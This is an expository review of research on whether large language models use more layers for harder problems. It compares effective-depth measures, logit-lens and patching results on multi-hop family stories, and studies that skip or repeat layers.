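Qwen 3 32B differed in using all of its layers, but the Qwen models also seemed to use the same number of layers whatever the problem. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. This finding comes from a manual inspection of four examples, but it suggests that fixed depth may come from how large language models are trained, rather than being unavoidable in a transformer.

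Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three tasks: HellaSwag, GSM8K (grade-school math) and AIME24 (high-school contest problems). They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where updates switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it
- the layer where the logit lens prediction has moved at least halfway to the final one, measured by KL divergence
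- the layer where the top five tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30 percent

The table gives effective depth as a share of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B and in a version trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Update direction | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Base | KL divergence | 95% | 91% | 94% |
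| Base | Top-five overlap | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Long reasoning | Update direction | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| Long reasoning | KL divergence | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Long reasoning | Top-five overlap | 97% | 92% | 92% |

Neither harder tasks nor long-reasoning training raised effective depth consistently. Effective depth varied much more with the measure than with the task, and changing the measure shifted the base model's result on HellaSwag by as much as 28 percentage points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, for example, effective depth by the KL measure was 75 percent on HellaSwag, 7 percent on GSM8K and 89 percent on AIME24.

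### Family stories with a known number of steps

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, controlled difficulty more tightly. They generated stories like the one about Sam and Max, each with a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, or hops, and no distracting facts. Each story ended just before the answer, always a single token such as "uncle", so the model could not write out its reasoning first. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories for each number of hops.

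In all of these models, family words became highly probable under the logit lens about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, but these models did poorly on the task. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

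The last layers sometimes made the answer worse. Phi-4-Reasoning's top prediction was right for up to 50 percent of 10-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the final layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. The researchers think this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on. If so, accuracy measured on the final output would greatly understate how often the model had computed the right answer.

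The researchers ran causal patching on up to 30 stories per setting in a subset of the models. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also began to arrive at the final token earlier on average, so the process may have shifted to earlier layers without taking up more of them. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, information still left earlier but did not arrive earlier. This fits better with the researchers' conclusion that longer chains engage more layers in moving information between tokens. However, stories with more hops also contain more text, so the experiment cannot fully separate difficulty from length.

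The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. LoRA made limited changes to the attention parts only, while full fine-tuning could change every weight.

| Result | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers appear earlier for short chains | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Long chains use more layers to move information | Yes | Yes, with more layers used overall |
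| Works on longer chains than those in training | Yes | Less well |
| Keeps general language ability | Mostly | No |

The effect was therefore clearest in models that had lost their other abilities. GPT-2 XL's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text was 14.2 before fine-tuning, 14.5 after LoRA and more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model needs some layers for other work, such as assembling word pieces in the early layers, which leaves fewer for long chains. They also suggest the fully fine-tuned models did worse on longer chains because they had already learned to use their full depth on the training stories.

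### Why the conclusions differ

One difference is the number of tokens measured. Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and Csordás and colleagues combined effects from several positions. Suppose 95 of an answer's 100 tokens need 20 layers on any problem, while the other five need 20 on an easy problem and 28 on a hard one. The average would be 20 layers on the easy problem and only 20.4 on the hard one.

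Depth use seems to vary widely between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a tuned lens to find the layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, this was around layer 5 for words such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia recalled a fact three tokens long, the tokens reached the top at about layers 27, 20 and 12, in that order. An early layer may rank "the" first simply because the word is common, before the model has taken in much context. But the pattern was similar when they used the last time a token rose to the top instead of the first.

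In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the share of tokens whose predictions settled only in about the last 15 percent of layers. Across eight model settings and four sets of hard questions, answers with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, and each individual correlation came from only five groups of answers. The result doesn't show that harder questions use more layers. If late settling simply tracked difficulty, we would expect it to go with lower accuracy.

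A model that writes out its reasoning can also handle a harder problem by writing more tokens instead of using more layers for each one. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted MATH problems by the number of equations they involve. Without written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 45.5 percent on problems with one equation to 15.4 percent on those with seven or more. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82 and 88 percent, while the average answer grew from 558 to 839 tokens. A model can therefore use the same number of layers per token and still do more computation on harder problems. The family stories allowed only one token, so models could not add computation this way.

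How difficulty is defined also matters. AIME24 is harder than HellaSwag for people, but the two differ in subject, format and length, and neither has a known number of steps that the model must complete in order. Adding a hop to a family story changes the input much less.

Even with better control of difficulty, different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same models and stories. Curth and colleagues also applied the update measures to their family stories. In models without fine-tuning, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent, even where the logit lens or patching showed a pattern. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues also counts only effects on future tokens, so it would not change if a hard question made the model use more layers for the current token alone.

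### Skipping and repeating layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate path through a trained model for each question by skipping or repeating blocks of up to four layers. They ran 200 simulations per question, rewarding correct answers and penalizing long paths. On the easiest of five levels of math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 10.0 percent with the normal path to 84.2 percent with the best path found. On the hardest level, it rose from 12.4 to 47.8 percent.

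The paths for harder problems used early, middle and late layers more evenly, especially in the 8-billion-parameter models. This could be because hard problems need a wider range of layers. It could also be because fewer changes to the normal path work on hard problems, so the successful paths stay closer to it. The normal path is perfectly even because it uses every layer once.

The search also had access to the correct answers, so some of its successes were probably luck. On ARC-Easy, the six models scored between 24.8 and 76.0 percent without the search, and all scored exactly 95.8 percent with it. If each path gave one of four answers at random, at least one of ten paths would be right about 94 percent of the time.

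Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, checked for this kind of luck on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. When they reordered the answer options, two-thirds of the paths that had seemed to work failed. But choosing a path using only a puzzle's worked examples still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.1 to 42.9 percent. The same method did not help Qwen3-8B, which had already solved 73.3 percent of the puzzles. Most of the helpful paths made one extra pass through a short block of early or middle layers.

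In a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that harder math problems more often required a changed path in most models. This is partly true by definition, because when the normal path fails more often, a larger share of the problems that the search can solve will need a different path. They also found a shorter working path for 71.9 percent of the questions that the models already answered correctly.

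An ordinary model takes none of these paths. In normal use it runs all its layers, even when a shorter path shows that it could reach the answer with fewer. When repeating layers helps, that shows only that extra computation would have been useful.

### Applying this to learned spans

The same problems affect Bhargava's proposal, which is based on comparing words with image regions rather than inputs of known difficulty. Averaging over the training data could also hide a link between a static span and difficulty, just as averaging depth over an answer can hide a few deep tokens.

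Researchers could test this better by giving family stories to a model with dynamic spans. They could add hops while using filler sentences to keep the length fixed, then add filler while keeping the number of hops fixed. If the spans grew only with the filler, they would depend on the distance to the relevant words, not on how hard the problem is. Causal patching could then show whether the model used the distant relations that the longer spans made available.
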